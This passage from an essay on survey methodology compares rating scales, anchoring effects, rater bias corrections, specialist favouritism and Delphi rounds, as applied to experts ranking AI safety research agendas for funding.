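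Ratings may also be a poor choice when there are few judgments per item. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) found that when people judged how positive or negative words and phrases were, ratings were less reliable than best-worst choices, especially with five or fewer judgments per item. The difference may not be the same size for research agendas, which are much harder to judge than words, but an average of 5.2 ratings per area is close to the range where ratings did worst.

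### What ratings do well

Ratings can show that no agenda on a list deserves funding. Suppose a funder asks experts to assess six weak agendas. If the experts compare them with each other, one will come first, and the funder may conclude that it is worth supporting. If they rate each agenda separately, all six can score below 3. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* notes that choice experiments reveal people's preferences only relative to some reference option.

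In the 2025 survey, eight areas scored below 3 on importance, which means their raters on balance disagreed that solving them would significantly reduce severe harm. Yet 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both statements. Comparisons between areas could not have shown that nearly every respondent saw something worth funding. But these absolute levels depend on respondents meaning roughly the same thing by "agree".

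Funders can also use absolute scores to set a minimum. In the CHNRI method, which produced the newborn-health survey, organisers can exclude ideas that score too low on a chosen criterion before they rank the rest. Health researchers have published more than 200 exercises that used this method. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* attributes its popularity partly to its low cost and easily understood scores from 0 to 100%.

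Items are also easy to add later. O'Brien and colleagues could send the 16 suggested directions to a new group of experts and add the results to the existing table, if the new raters resemble the old ones and use the scale the same way. Adding a 41st agenda to a list of 40 requires one more rating per criterion from each expert, while a full pairwise comparison would require 40 more judgments.

Ratings are quick mainly because fewer are needed than pairwise comparisons, not because each one takes less time. In an experiment on computer-generated gestures, *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) found that participants finished a page of pairwise comparisons about six seconds faster than a page of ratings. In a survey about liberal democracy, *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* found that comparisons took longer than ratings but gave more reliable answers. The time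 per question evidently depends on the design.

Rating 40 agendas on two criteria in the invented survey would take 80 answers per expert, or 4,000 from all 50. Comparing every pair on both criteria would take 1,560 answers per expert. O'Brien and colleagues told respondents to expect about ten minutes per category, which has about five areas on average. At that pace, 40 agendas would take about an hour and a quarter, although much of that time would go on written comments that a shorter survey could leave out.

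If all 50 experts finished, each agenda would have 50 ratings on each criterion, about as many as Yoshida and colleagues needed for a stable order. If each expert rated only four agendas, roughly the share of the list that respondents covered in the 2025 survey, each agenda would have five.

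## How raters use scales differently, and how anchors move them

Two experts with the same opinion of an agenda can give it different scores because they use the scale differently, and an expert's score can also change depending on which example they read. With about five raters per area, as in the 2025 survey, one rater's habits can move an area many places in the ranking.

### One opinion, several sets of scores

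Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, hold the same opinion of the six agendas. Both think evaluations are the best use of the money, followed by monitoring, interpretability, oversight, model-weight security and theory. Each row of the table shows one way to express that opinion on a 1–5 scale.

| Pattern | Evaluations | Monitoring | Interpretability | Oversight | Security | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
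| Balanced | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Severe | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extreme | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreeing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| At the ceiling | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A severe rater scores everything lower. Suppose Ana is balanced and Ben is severe, taking one point off every agenda he scores. If both score all six agendas, the order doesn't change. But if Ben scores only the first three and Ana only the last three, monitoring, interpretability, oversight and security all get a 3, and the ranking no longer shows the difference both raters see between second and fifth place. Lenient raters cause the same problem in reverse. Respondents to the 2025 survey chose which categories to rate, so its ranking could have this error.

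Some raters stay near the middle of a scale and others prefer its ends. If Ana stays near the middle and Ben uses the ends, their average scores for the six agendas are 4.5, 4.5, 4, 2.5, 2 and 2. Both would accept that order, but Ben's scores account for 2.0 of the 2.5 points between first and last place. Only Ben's scores put monitoring above interpretability. A funder who divided money in proportion to the averages would mostly be following Ben's scores.

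This matters more when the two disagree. If Ana holds the opposite opinion and answers 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, the averages become 4, 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2.5. The agendas end up in exactly Ben's order, as if Ana had not answered. Ben may know the agendas better and see larger differences between them, or he may prefer strong answers, and the scores alone can't show which.

The agreeing pattern looks like leniency but has another cause. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, describe it as a tendency to agree with any question, however it is worded. A reversed statement can expose it. If Ben agrees that solving a problem would greatly reduce harm and later agrees that solving it would make little difference, we learn little about the problem from his agreement.

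A rater who gives the evaluations agenda the top score of 5 and then reaches a better agenda can only give another 5. Some ties are unavoidable on any short scale. A rater with 40 agendas and five possible scores must give at least eight agendas the same score.

### A survey near the top of its scale

Experts mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale in a 2023 survey on safety practices at AI companies. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. The survey presented 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks). Respondents rated their agreement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

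On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice, and the mean score across all 50 practices was 1.39. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. The median answer was the highest possible for 33 of the practices, so ranking by medians would tie 33 practices for first place. Means separate the top practices only slightly better. The practices ranked third to tenth have means from 1.80 to 1.72, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.10. The means do separate the ends of the list, with 1.90 for assessing a model's risks before deployment and 0.44 for notifying other companies before deployment.

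Much of this agreement is probably real, since several companies already followed some of the practices. But Schuett and colleagues suspect their abstract wording raised it. They did not specify how or when a company should carry out each practice, and respondents could support all 50 without giving anything up. Agreeing always meant supporting a safety practice, so a habit of agreeing would also have raised every score. These problems don't undermine the survey's stated purpose of finding practices with broad support. But a funder who used the same format to choose between agendas would mainly learn that experts like most of them.

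Schuett and colleagues also report that company staff agreed more on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16). But averaging their published results for each practice gives about 1.4 for both groups, so the gap may not exist. If it does, it could come from different opinions or from different habits of agreement.

### When averages reverse the order

A mean treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the answers only have an order. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, checked every article that mentioned Likert ratings in three psychology journals and found that all those that analysed ordered answers treated them as ordinary numbers. They show that this can create a difference where none exists, hide a real one or reverse it, and that averaging several such ratings doesn't solve the problem.

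A 1-to-5 scale can reverse the order of two agendas. Suppose each expert has an opinion on a finer scale with no upper or lower limit, and answers with the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Opinions of both agendas are normally distributed. Those of evaluations have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while those of model-weight security are higher on average but more divided, with a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2. The average rating is then 4.48 for evaluations but only 4.23 for security, because the scale cuts the most enthusiastic opinions of security down to 5 and leaves most of the low ones about where they were.

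The full distribution of answers would reveal a reason for caution that the averages hide. In this example, 60% of experts give security a 5, but only 50% give evaluations a 5. Schuett and colleagues found a similar pattern. More respondents strongly agreed with assessing risks before training a model (78%) than with having a significant fraction of staff work on safety (73%). Yet risk assessment had the lower mean, 1.65 against 1.69, because 6% disagreed with it and nobody disagreed with the staffing practice. The answers don't show which practice would have had stronger support on a finer scale.

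If experts disagreed equally about both agendas, the one with the higher underlying mean would also get the higher average rating. Averages are therefore least trustworthy for comparing a divisive agenda with a widely liked one near the end of the scale.

### How strong anchoring is

An anchor is a number, an example or an earlier answer that pulls a later judgment towards it. In a typical experiment, people say whether a quantity is above or below a given number and then estimate the quantity. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, combined 2,601 effect sizes, about half of them from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations (95% interval 0.765 to 0.884), and it stayed large after adjustment for publication bias. Results varied widely between studies. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, belonged to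 a different dimension from the quantity being estimated, or was only incidentally in view. So an item's number on a list is unlikely to affect its score much, but a sample score or budget might.

The basic anchoring effect replicates well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated tests of 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, and ten of the effects replicated consistently. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* reports that anchoring of factual estimates was stronger in these replications than in the original study. It also notes that only a handful of published studies had documented anchoring in how consumers value products. Scoring a research agenda is partly a factual forecast and partly a valuation, so this evidence only partly applies.

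Expertise does not prevent anchoring. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants who decided matters such as damages and prison terms. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without one. The second figure is probably larger because it compares high anchors with low ones, and so includes the pull in both directions. In one series of experiments it reviews, participants including professional judges moved their sentences towards a prosecutor's demand even when they knew the number was random. The meta-analysis found some signs of publication bias and only preliminary evidence that legal expertise changes the size of the effect.

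However, the experiment closest to scoring research found no evidence of anchoring. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) asked 108 computer-science researchers to review an invented paper. One group saw an animated chart of the results. The other saw a frozen frame in which the method improved on its baseline by less than 2%. After scoring the paper, this second group was told that a technical error had frozen the chart and could revise its scores. Anchoring on the low first scores would have kept the revised scores below those of the group that saw the full chart from the start, but the two groups' scores were about equal. A randomly chosen score from the full-chart group was higher than a randomly chosen revised score 50% of the time for the overall rating and 49% for the rating of the paper's evidence.

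The test could have missed a moderate effect. Before revision, the frozen chart had lowered overall scores only slightly, with a 59% chance that a full-chart score was higher than a frozen-chart score (p = 0.058). Even if no reviewer had changed a score, the difference would have fallen just short of statistical significance. The rating of evidence gave a better test because its initial difference was clear (64%, p = 0.0096), and the result makes it unlikely that reviewers stick entirely to their first scores. But a frozen image is an unusually clear reason to revise, and new arguments about alignment theory are easier to dismiss.

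### Anchors inside a survey

Whether an anchor changes a ranking depends partly on how anchoring works, and Bystranowski and colleagues describe two main theories. In the first, people look for evidence that fits the anchor, which changes their opinion. In the second, the anchor changes only how they use the response scale. One experiment supports the second theory, because a higher demand from a plaintiff raised the damages that participants awarded without changing how severe they thought the harm was, but the evidence overall doesn't clearly favor either theory. If all experts saw the same sample score and it changed only their use of the scale, the scores for every agenda might move together, leaving their order unchanged. If the sample brought to mind arguments for one agenda, that agenda could rise above others.

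Verbal labels such as "strongly agree" are meant to give everyone the same reference points. King and colleagues consider them helpful but often insufficient, because people can still set different standards for the same words. Numerical thresholds like those in the 2025 survey narrow the meaning, but they also give everyone the same number to start from. Asking for an open-ended amount of money, such as how many millions an agenda deserves, looks especially risky. According to one theory of jury awards that Bystranowski and colleagues review, jurors agree fairly well on how much a defendant deserves punishment, but their dollar amounts are erratic and depend on whatever anchor is available.

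A survey can ask experts to name the best and worst agendas they know and to score the rest against those. King and colleagues warn that this often lowers reliability, because the answers depend on extreme cases that some people know and others don't. Examples supplied by the survey designer can also cause problems. Schuett and colleagues illustrated "enterprise risk management" with two technical frameworks, and 25.5% of respondents answered "I don't know". The effects of very extreme examples are uncertain. In some legal studies an absurdly high demand lowered the award, while in others it still raised the award.

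An expert's score for one agenda can anchor their score for the next, so the order of agendas matters. Suppose whichever agenda comes first gets half a point too much. If the survey always starts with interpretability, interpretability's average score will be half a point too high however many experts take part. If each expert instead sees 40 agendas in a random order, interpretability comes first for about one expert in 40, and its average error falls to about 0.01 points. Randomising takes almost no effort, but it balances the effect across agendas instead of removing it from each answer, so a fair amount of noise remains with five raters per agenda.

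An expert's rating of an agenda can depend on the other agendas on the list. A sound agenda may look ordinary among 39 excellent ones and outstanding among 39 weak ones. Randomizing the order doesn't help if the whole list shifts everyone's standard. To test for this, designers could give random groups of experts different lists with a few agendas in common and compare the scores of those agendas. Without some check of this kind, ratings of the same agenda from separate surveys are hard to compare.

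### Corrections and what they assume

The most common correction is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that everyone has the same average and spread. In the case where Ana and Ben hold opposite opinions, this removes most of Ben's advantage, and all six averages fall within about 0.2 of zero.

Standardising assumes that raters' real opinions have the same average and spread. If Ana thinks all six agendas deserve money and Ben thinks none do, both end up with an average of zero, and a real difference in optimism disappears. The error is worse when experts rate different agendas. Suppose both use the balanced pattern, but Ana scores only the first three agendas (5, 4, 4) and Ben only the last three (3, 3, 2). After standardising, the two agendas Ana scored 4, monitoring and interpretability, get −0.71, while the two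 Ben scored 3, oversight and security, get +0.71. This reverses the raw scores' order, which was correct and which both experts agree on.

An additive model is a milder correction that treats each score as the agenda's value plus the rater's leniency plus random error, and estimates leniency from agendas that several people have rated. It assumes that a severe rater scores every agenda lower by the same amount, so it can't correct for raters who spread their scores more widely. It also requires raters to have scored enough of the same agendas. Suppose random error has a standard deviation of 0.9 points per rating, and leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across experts. If the analyst estimates each expert's leniency from *n* agendas that everyone scores, the estimate has an error variance of 0.81/*n*, while ignoring leniency leaves a variance of 0.25. Subtracting the estimate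 from an expert's other scores therefore reduces error only when there are four or more common agendas.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote a chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning who tried adjusting scores for reviewers' habits and generally found it "significantly harmful". They say the likely reasons are that each reviewer gives a conference only a few scores and that reviewers' habits are more complicated than scoring every paper too high or too low by the same amount.

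Ordinal regression does not assume that steps on the scale are equal. It uses the model from the security example, with a continuous opinion behind each answer, and estimates the thresholds at which an expert moves from one score to the next. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial with free software. The usual version, called ordered probit, assumes that opinions are normally distributed and, in its simplest form, that all raters share the same thresholds. Separate thresholds for each rater could describe both Ana and Ben, but a five-point scale needs four per person, so the 2025 survey would require estimating 212 thresholds for its 53 respondents from 546 assessments. Detecting a reversal also requires an estimate of how divided experts are on each agenda, and five ratings are hardly enough for that.

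Anchoring vignettes measure scale use directly by having every respondent rate the same invented people. King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. People in China reported having more say, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. Respondents also rated five invented people on the same scale. Comparing each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of those five reversed the order of the two countries. Of the Chinese respondents, 40% rated their own say below that of a man who cannot vote and suffers in silence.

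Experts could likewise rate invented results, such as one project that cuts the yearly chance of a model theft from 10% to 9% and another that cuts it to 5%. Suppose Ana, a balanced rater, gives these projects a 2 and a 4, and Ben, a severe rater, gives them a 1 and a 3. Ana's 3 for oversight and Ben's 2 each fall between that rater's scores for the two projects, so the recoded answers match.

The vignette method requires each person to use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the real question, and everyone to see a given vignette as the same level of the thing measured. The second condition is hard to meet when vignettes describe research. An engineer and a theorist may actually disagree about the value of a promising interpretability project, and the correction would then remove the disagreement that the survey was supposed to measure. Vignettes should therefore describe results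 instead. Even then, experts may disagree about how much harm a given result would prevent.

Wang and Shah study what an analyst can infer from scores while assuming only that each rater gives a better item a higher score. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score a different item, assigned at random. Choosing the item with the higher score isn't guaranteed to identify the better item more often than a coin toss would, because one reviewer might score everything higher than the other. Comparing mean or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat a coin toss either, even with many reviewers who each score one item.

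A randomised rule does, by choosing the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + *w*)/2, where *w* rises with the gap *d* between the scores, for example *w* = *d*/(1 + *d*). Suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.2, and each goes to a different reviewer, one who reports the true value and one who adds 1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2, and the rule picks the better item 81% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.2, and the rule picks the better item 36% of the time. The average is 58%, which is above 50% because the gap is larger when the better item has the higher score.

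With this protection, the rule would be right only 69% of the time if both reviewers reported the true values, while choosing the higher score would always be right. Few funders would accept a rule that decides grants partly by chance. The result matters less as a way to choose grants than as evidence against the common belief that only the order of a rater's scores is useful when scales differ. Wang and Shah also prove that, when each reviewer scores a pair of items and every true ranking is equally likely, a method that uses the scores can beat any method that uses only their order. But their proofs require each reviewer to give different scores to items of different value, which nobody can do for 40 agendas on a five-point scale.

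## Who is asked, and experts who rate only their own field

Respondents to the 2025 survey chose which categories to rate, so the averages for two distant fields may come from entirely different people. That leaves little basis for correcting for differences in how people rate. The design is reasonable because specialists know which results in their field have held up and which problems remain. But they also have the most to gain from funding for their field, in grants, jobs and influence.

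Specialists can overrate their field even if they have nothing to gain. *The Quality of Expertise*, a theoretical paper, starts from the fact that people research a question because they expect the work to pay off. Suppose 20 researchers estimate the promise of alignment theory, each with some error, and the five with the highest estimates enter the field. The 20 estimates may be right on average, but those five will probably be too high on average. A survey about alignment theory would ask the five researchers who entered the field.

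### Two fields with no raters in common

Suppose interpretability specialists give interpretability an average of 4, and security specialists give model-weight security an average of 3. The table shows three possible explanations for the difference and, for each, the scores both groups would give if they rated both agendas.

| Explanation | Interpretability specialists: interpretability, security | Security specialists: interpretability, security | Average gap within raters | True gap |
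|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability specialists score everything one point too high | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability specialists score only their own field one point too high | 4, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Interpretability is one point better | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 1 | 1 |

If each group rates only its own field, the analyst sees average ratings of 4 and 3 in all three cases. Each average is the sum of an agenda's merit and its raters' generosity, which gives two equations with four unknowns. More raters would make the averages more precise but would not show which explanation is correct. To get an answer, the analyst has to make an assumption that the data can't supply, such as that both groups are equally generous, so the whole gap reflects merit, or that both fields are equally good, so none of it does.

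If the specialists rate both agendas, the analyst can subtract each person's score for one agenda from their score for the other, which removes the effect of some people rating everything generously. This gives the right answer in the first and third rows, but half of the favoritism remains in the second. Specialists from both fields have to rate both agendas, because if only the interpretability specialists did, the second row would show a gap of a full point.

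Even with full overlap, readers cannot tell from the scores whether specialists favor their own field or know more about it. The scores in the second row would be the same if interpretability really were one point better and only its specialists knew enough to see it.

Comparisons between agendas are also more precise when more people rate both. If random error has a standard deviation of 0.9 points per rating, as assumed earlier, the average difference between two agendas has a standard error of 0.40 when ten people rate both. Two fields can also be compared through a third. If ten people rate interpretability and monitoring, and ten others rate monitoring and security, the standard error for interpretability against security is 0.57. Respondents to the 2025 survey covered roughly two categories each, and people who choose two will tend to choose related ones, so comparisons between distant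 fields are probably imprecise.

### Which way specialists lean

Researchers have studied specialists' bias mostly in medical grant review, and the two largest studies here seem to disagree. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes the method, which Li applied to almost 100,000 applications. A reviewer counted as related to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of related permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional related permanent member raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much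 as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in the application's quality.

Li measured quality by later citations and publications, including those of rejected applicants who published the work anyway. Having related reviewers helped applications that went on to do well more than it helped weak ones, which suggests that these reviewers had real expertise. In the draft, treating related applicants as if they were unrelated would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%, so the reviewers' expertise helped slightly more than their bias hurt. But citations may exaggerate the benefit of expertise, because reviewers who have cited an applicant belong to the community that will later cite the applicant's new work.

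Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* that specialists were harsher on work close to their own. They ran a grant competition at a US medical school with 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. Each of 142 researchers, from inside and outside the field, scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them. Researchers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. After adjustment for each reviewer's general severity, scores were about 0.9 points higher when the reviewer's and proposal's subject keywords overlapped least than when they overlapped most.

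Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. They looked for signs of self-interest, such as an especially strong reaction to the closest proposals or a difference between senior and junior reviewers, and found none. But the comparison by seniority used only 689 of the 2,130 scores, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it could have missed a substantial difference.

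Hiding the applicants' names may explain part of the contrast with Li, whose reviewers knew the names, but it can't easily explain all of it. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) looked for the same pattern in 1,450 unblinded evaluations, and in a talk that year Gallo (2016) reported that reviewers with more expertise tended to be harsher.

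A better explanation is that the studies define closeness differently. Li's related reviewers had cited the applicant, so they had probably found that person's work useful. Boudreau and colleagues measured shared subject matter, and a reviewer can share a subject with a rival or with someone whose approach they reject. If so, knowing a subject makes reviewers more critical of a detailed proposal, while commitment to a line of work makes them favor that work.

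Ratings of whole agendas are probably closer to the second case. A survey's short description of interpretability contains few technical flaws to find, and interpretability researchers will know that it describes the field they chose. Specialists might still rate tractability more harshly than importance because they remember failed attempts, but one study of cancer researchers points the other way. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, 63% of forecasts by specialists in a study's topic put the chance of success at 75% or more, compared with 51% of forecasts by researchers with general expertise. The specialists were no more accurate, and may have been slightly less so.

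### Reputation as a guide

A funder could try to avoid the problem by asking only the most respected people in each field. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether reputation predicts accuracy. In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 experts in health, ecology and biosecurity rated how well they expected each other to do on factual questions in their area, then answered the questions. Their ratings were consistent and generally favoured people with more years of experience, even when the experts had met only through introductions of about a minute.

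Reputation had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop. But each workshop was small, and the average correlation in the final round, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.18 in favor of the more respected experts. So reputation may help a little, but not enough to justify a panel of famous names. In five of the six workshops, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as its most respected member, or more accurate. This comparison favors the group because it uses that member's answers from before the discussion.

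These results don't contradict Li or Boudreau and colleagues. They concern which people to choose within a field, and provide little evidence about how those people would compare it with another. Choosing specialists also doesn't guarantee agreement. In 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders, reviewers picked for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to disagree less.

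### Letting the users of research vote

In medicine, the James Lind Alliance (2021), a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, brings together patients, carers and clinicians to choose ten priorities for research on a condition. Researchers who aren't clinicians can help but not vote, and the Alliance excludes organisations with significant commercial interests, such as drug companies.

O'Connor, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Research priorities for faecal incontinence in adults*, followed the method in these steps:

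1. A steering group of patients and healthcare professionals set the scope.
2. An open survey asked what research should address. From 512 people, the organisers collected 991 questions.
3. An information specialist and part of the steering group merged these into 54 summary questions. The team then checked that existing guidelines and systematic reviews had not already answered them.
4. In a second survey, 373 people each picked up to ten questions. The organisers ranked the questions separately for professionals and for people with experience of the condition, then added the two ranks so that the larger group could not outvote the smaller.
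5. The leading 26 questions went to a workshop of 13 patients and 15 professionals. Three mixed groups discussed and ranked them, and the organisers combined the results. New groups repeated the ranking before the whole room agreed on the final ten.

In the second survey, only three questions appeared in both groups' top tens. People with experience of the condition ranked the effect of needing public toilets often or urgently second of 54, while professionals ranked it 48th. Professionals ranked nerve-stimulation treatments first, and the other group ranked them 19th. The combined score doesn't show such splits, because a question ranked second and 48th gets the same total as one that both groups rank 25th.

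*Identifying research priorities for pituitary adenoma surgery* describes a similar survey with 33 questions. The professionals' top ten and the top ten of patients and their representatives again shared three questions, about as many as two randomly chosen top tens would share on average. A panel of professionals alone would have produced a very different list.

The people who use research may also want different things from those who carry it out. *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the priorities from 14 of these partnerships with clinical trials recruiting in the UK over the same period. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the partnerships' priorities, 37% in non-commercial trials and 86% in commercial trials. Education, psychological and physical therapies, diet and similar treatments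 made up 59%, 32% and 3% respectively.

Crowe and colleagues conclude that research neglects what patients and clinicians want. Their figures fit that conclusion but don't prove it. The partnerships list only unanswered questions, so if researchers have already tested many drugs, patients and clinicians could ask for other treatments without valuing drugs less. The trials also covered many more conditions than the 14 partnerships did. Still, even the non-commercial trials differed from the partnerships' priorities, which is a good reason to check researchers' priorities against those of the people who will use the results.

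The users of AI safety research include security staff, government evaluators and the engineers who run monitoring systems. They can say which unsolved problems hold up their work. They're less able to judge whether $10 million would solve one, so their votes are better evidence of importance than of tractability.

### Two AI safety panels from 2026

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leaders in existential risk work, answered a survey about where more resources should go. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average rating was +0.78 for takeover by people using AI, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI.

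That second average depends on who attended. Attendees who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. If more of the attendees had been from the first group, they could have reached the opposite conclusion.

Attendees could also pick up to three of 14 subfields that they thought deserved significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15% choosing it. Respondents to the 2025 survey could not have expressed this preference, because its list contained only technical research. Both results can be right, since a field can contain excellent projects and still need additional money less than another field does.

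Critics objected that the guest list favored one school of thought and that the recommended reading included memos promoting the top-ranked risk. The survey's author replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos and that attendees had themselves upvoted some of them. This reply weakens the second objection more than the first. If the organisers mostly invited people with similar views, the 43-to-16 majority for more resources gives a funder much less evidence about the field's views than about that school's.

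Asking two groups the same questions is a more direct test of how much the choice of panel affects the results. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) did this in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. They polled 14 people whom they describe as alignment researchers, then opened the poll to readers of an online forum. One statement in the poll was that additional work on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) is more important than additional work on existential risk. The panel included Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering, which works on s-risks. His affiliation doesn't make his answer wrong, but each of the 14 panelists accounts for about 7% of the panel's result.

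Brazilek and colleagues planned to publish a comparison of the two groups, but any difference will be hard to interpret. The forum readers volunteered and were invited to spend less than five minutes on the poll. One changed an answer substantially after learning from a comment what a question meant. Another took "animal suffering will not persist" to mean that suffering would fall to zero, which Tidmarsh said was not the intention. The groups could therefore differ in how they understood the statements as well as in what they believe.

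### Designing a fairer panel

Overlapping assignments are the most important remedy, because without them an analyst can't compare fields at all. Suppose the 40 agendas in the invented survey fall into eight fields of five, and the 50 experts divide about equally among the fields. If each expert rates the five agendas in their own field and five drawn at random from other fields, each gives ten answers per criterion instead of five. Each agenda then gets about six ratings from inside its field and six from outside.

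Keeping that balance equal across agendas also limits the effect of favoritism on the ranking. If insiders supply half of each agenda's ratings and all add 0.7 points to their own field, every agenda gains 0.35 points and the order doesn't change. If they supply 80% of one agenda's ratings and 20% of another's, the first gains 0.56 points and the second 0.14. An equal balance doesn't correct for one field's specialists being more partisan than another's, so the survey should also report the inside and outside averages separately. An agenda that outsiders rate as highly as insiders do is a safer choice than one with a large gap, which might come from favoritism or from knowledge that outsiders lack. When the gap is large, the funder can ask the insiders for their evidence.

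Adding outside raters may do little to help unfamiliar agendas. In the medical school experiment, Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers scored the most novel proposals lower, and that this penalty did not clearly depend on how close the reviewer was to the subject. The best choice is probably people from neighbouring fields, who can follow the arguments but would not receive the money.

Experts should also declare their employer, their current grants and the agendas for which they expect to seek funding. An analyst can then recalculate the ranking without the people who would benefit and see which agendas change rank. Excluding those people entirely would lose their knowledge, and Li's results suggest that this loss can outweigh the gain in fairness. Exclusion might also leave some agendas with hardly any qualified raters, because AI safety is a small field.

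A survey should publish separate results for each main group, such as company staff, academics and government evaluators, if the groups are large enough. With ten experts in each group and the same random error as before, the difference between two groups' average ratings for an agenda has a standard error of 0.40 points, so gaps smaller than about 0.8 could easily be noise. If the funder also wants one combined ranking, it should decide how to weight the groups before seeing the answers. Otherwise it could choose weights that favor the agendas it already prefers.

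## Delphi rounds

A panel with a fair mix of insiders and outsiders can still misjudge an agenda if the outsiders haven't seen the insiders' evidence. A Delphi study lets experts share such evidence in writing, without meeting.

### How a Delphi study works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at RAND, which advised the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes it as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between, designed to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Dalkey and Helmer asked seven people, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000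 and the last from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the right number lay in the final range.

*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) lists three features meant to correct the faults of committees. Answers are anonymous, because groups tend to follow whoever talks most, who is not reliably the most competent member. The organisers control the feedback, which keeps out irrelevant talk. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so the group can reach a result without anyone having to give in. Dalkey considered it normal for opinions to differ in the final round.

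For research agendas, the steps would be as follows:

1. Each expert scores the agendas privately.
2. The organisers send everyone the median and the interquartile range (the range that holds the middle half of the answers) and invite revisions.
3. Experts whose answers are still far from the median explain why. The organisers summarise these reasons and ask the others for counter-arguments.
4. Everyone reads the counter-arguments and scores the agendas again.

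The organisers also need a rule for when to stop. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a fixed series of four questionnaires. A fixed number is safer than stopping once the experts agree, because stopping only at agreement guarantees that every completed study ends in agreement.

More rounds may not improve accuracy. In one of Dalkey's experiments, ten graduate students answered factual questions more accurately in the second round than in the fourth. Dalkey could not tell whether they were tired or had run out of useful information. Yet *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most cases the spread of opinion kept shrinking from round to round. Growing agreement is therefore weak evidence that another round is worthwhile.

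*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) was an early use of the method for an AI research agenda. The organisers invited 32 experts, and 15 answered open questions about what researchers who forecast AI progress should study and how. The organisers merged the answers into a list, the participants commented on it, and 12 of them then scored each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Starting with open questions lets the experts propose the items themselves, so the list is less likely to omit directions they consider important.

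The two scores sometimes differed widely. One question, about how effective long-term forecasting can be, averaged 4.10 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility. The experts scored the list only once, so they did not revise their scores after seeing the group's. The exercise used Delphi mainly to create the list, and its ranking has the same weaknesses as any rating survey with seven to eleven answers per question.

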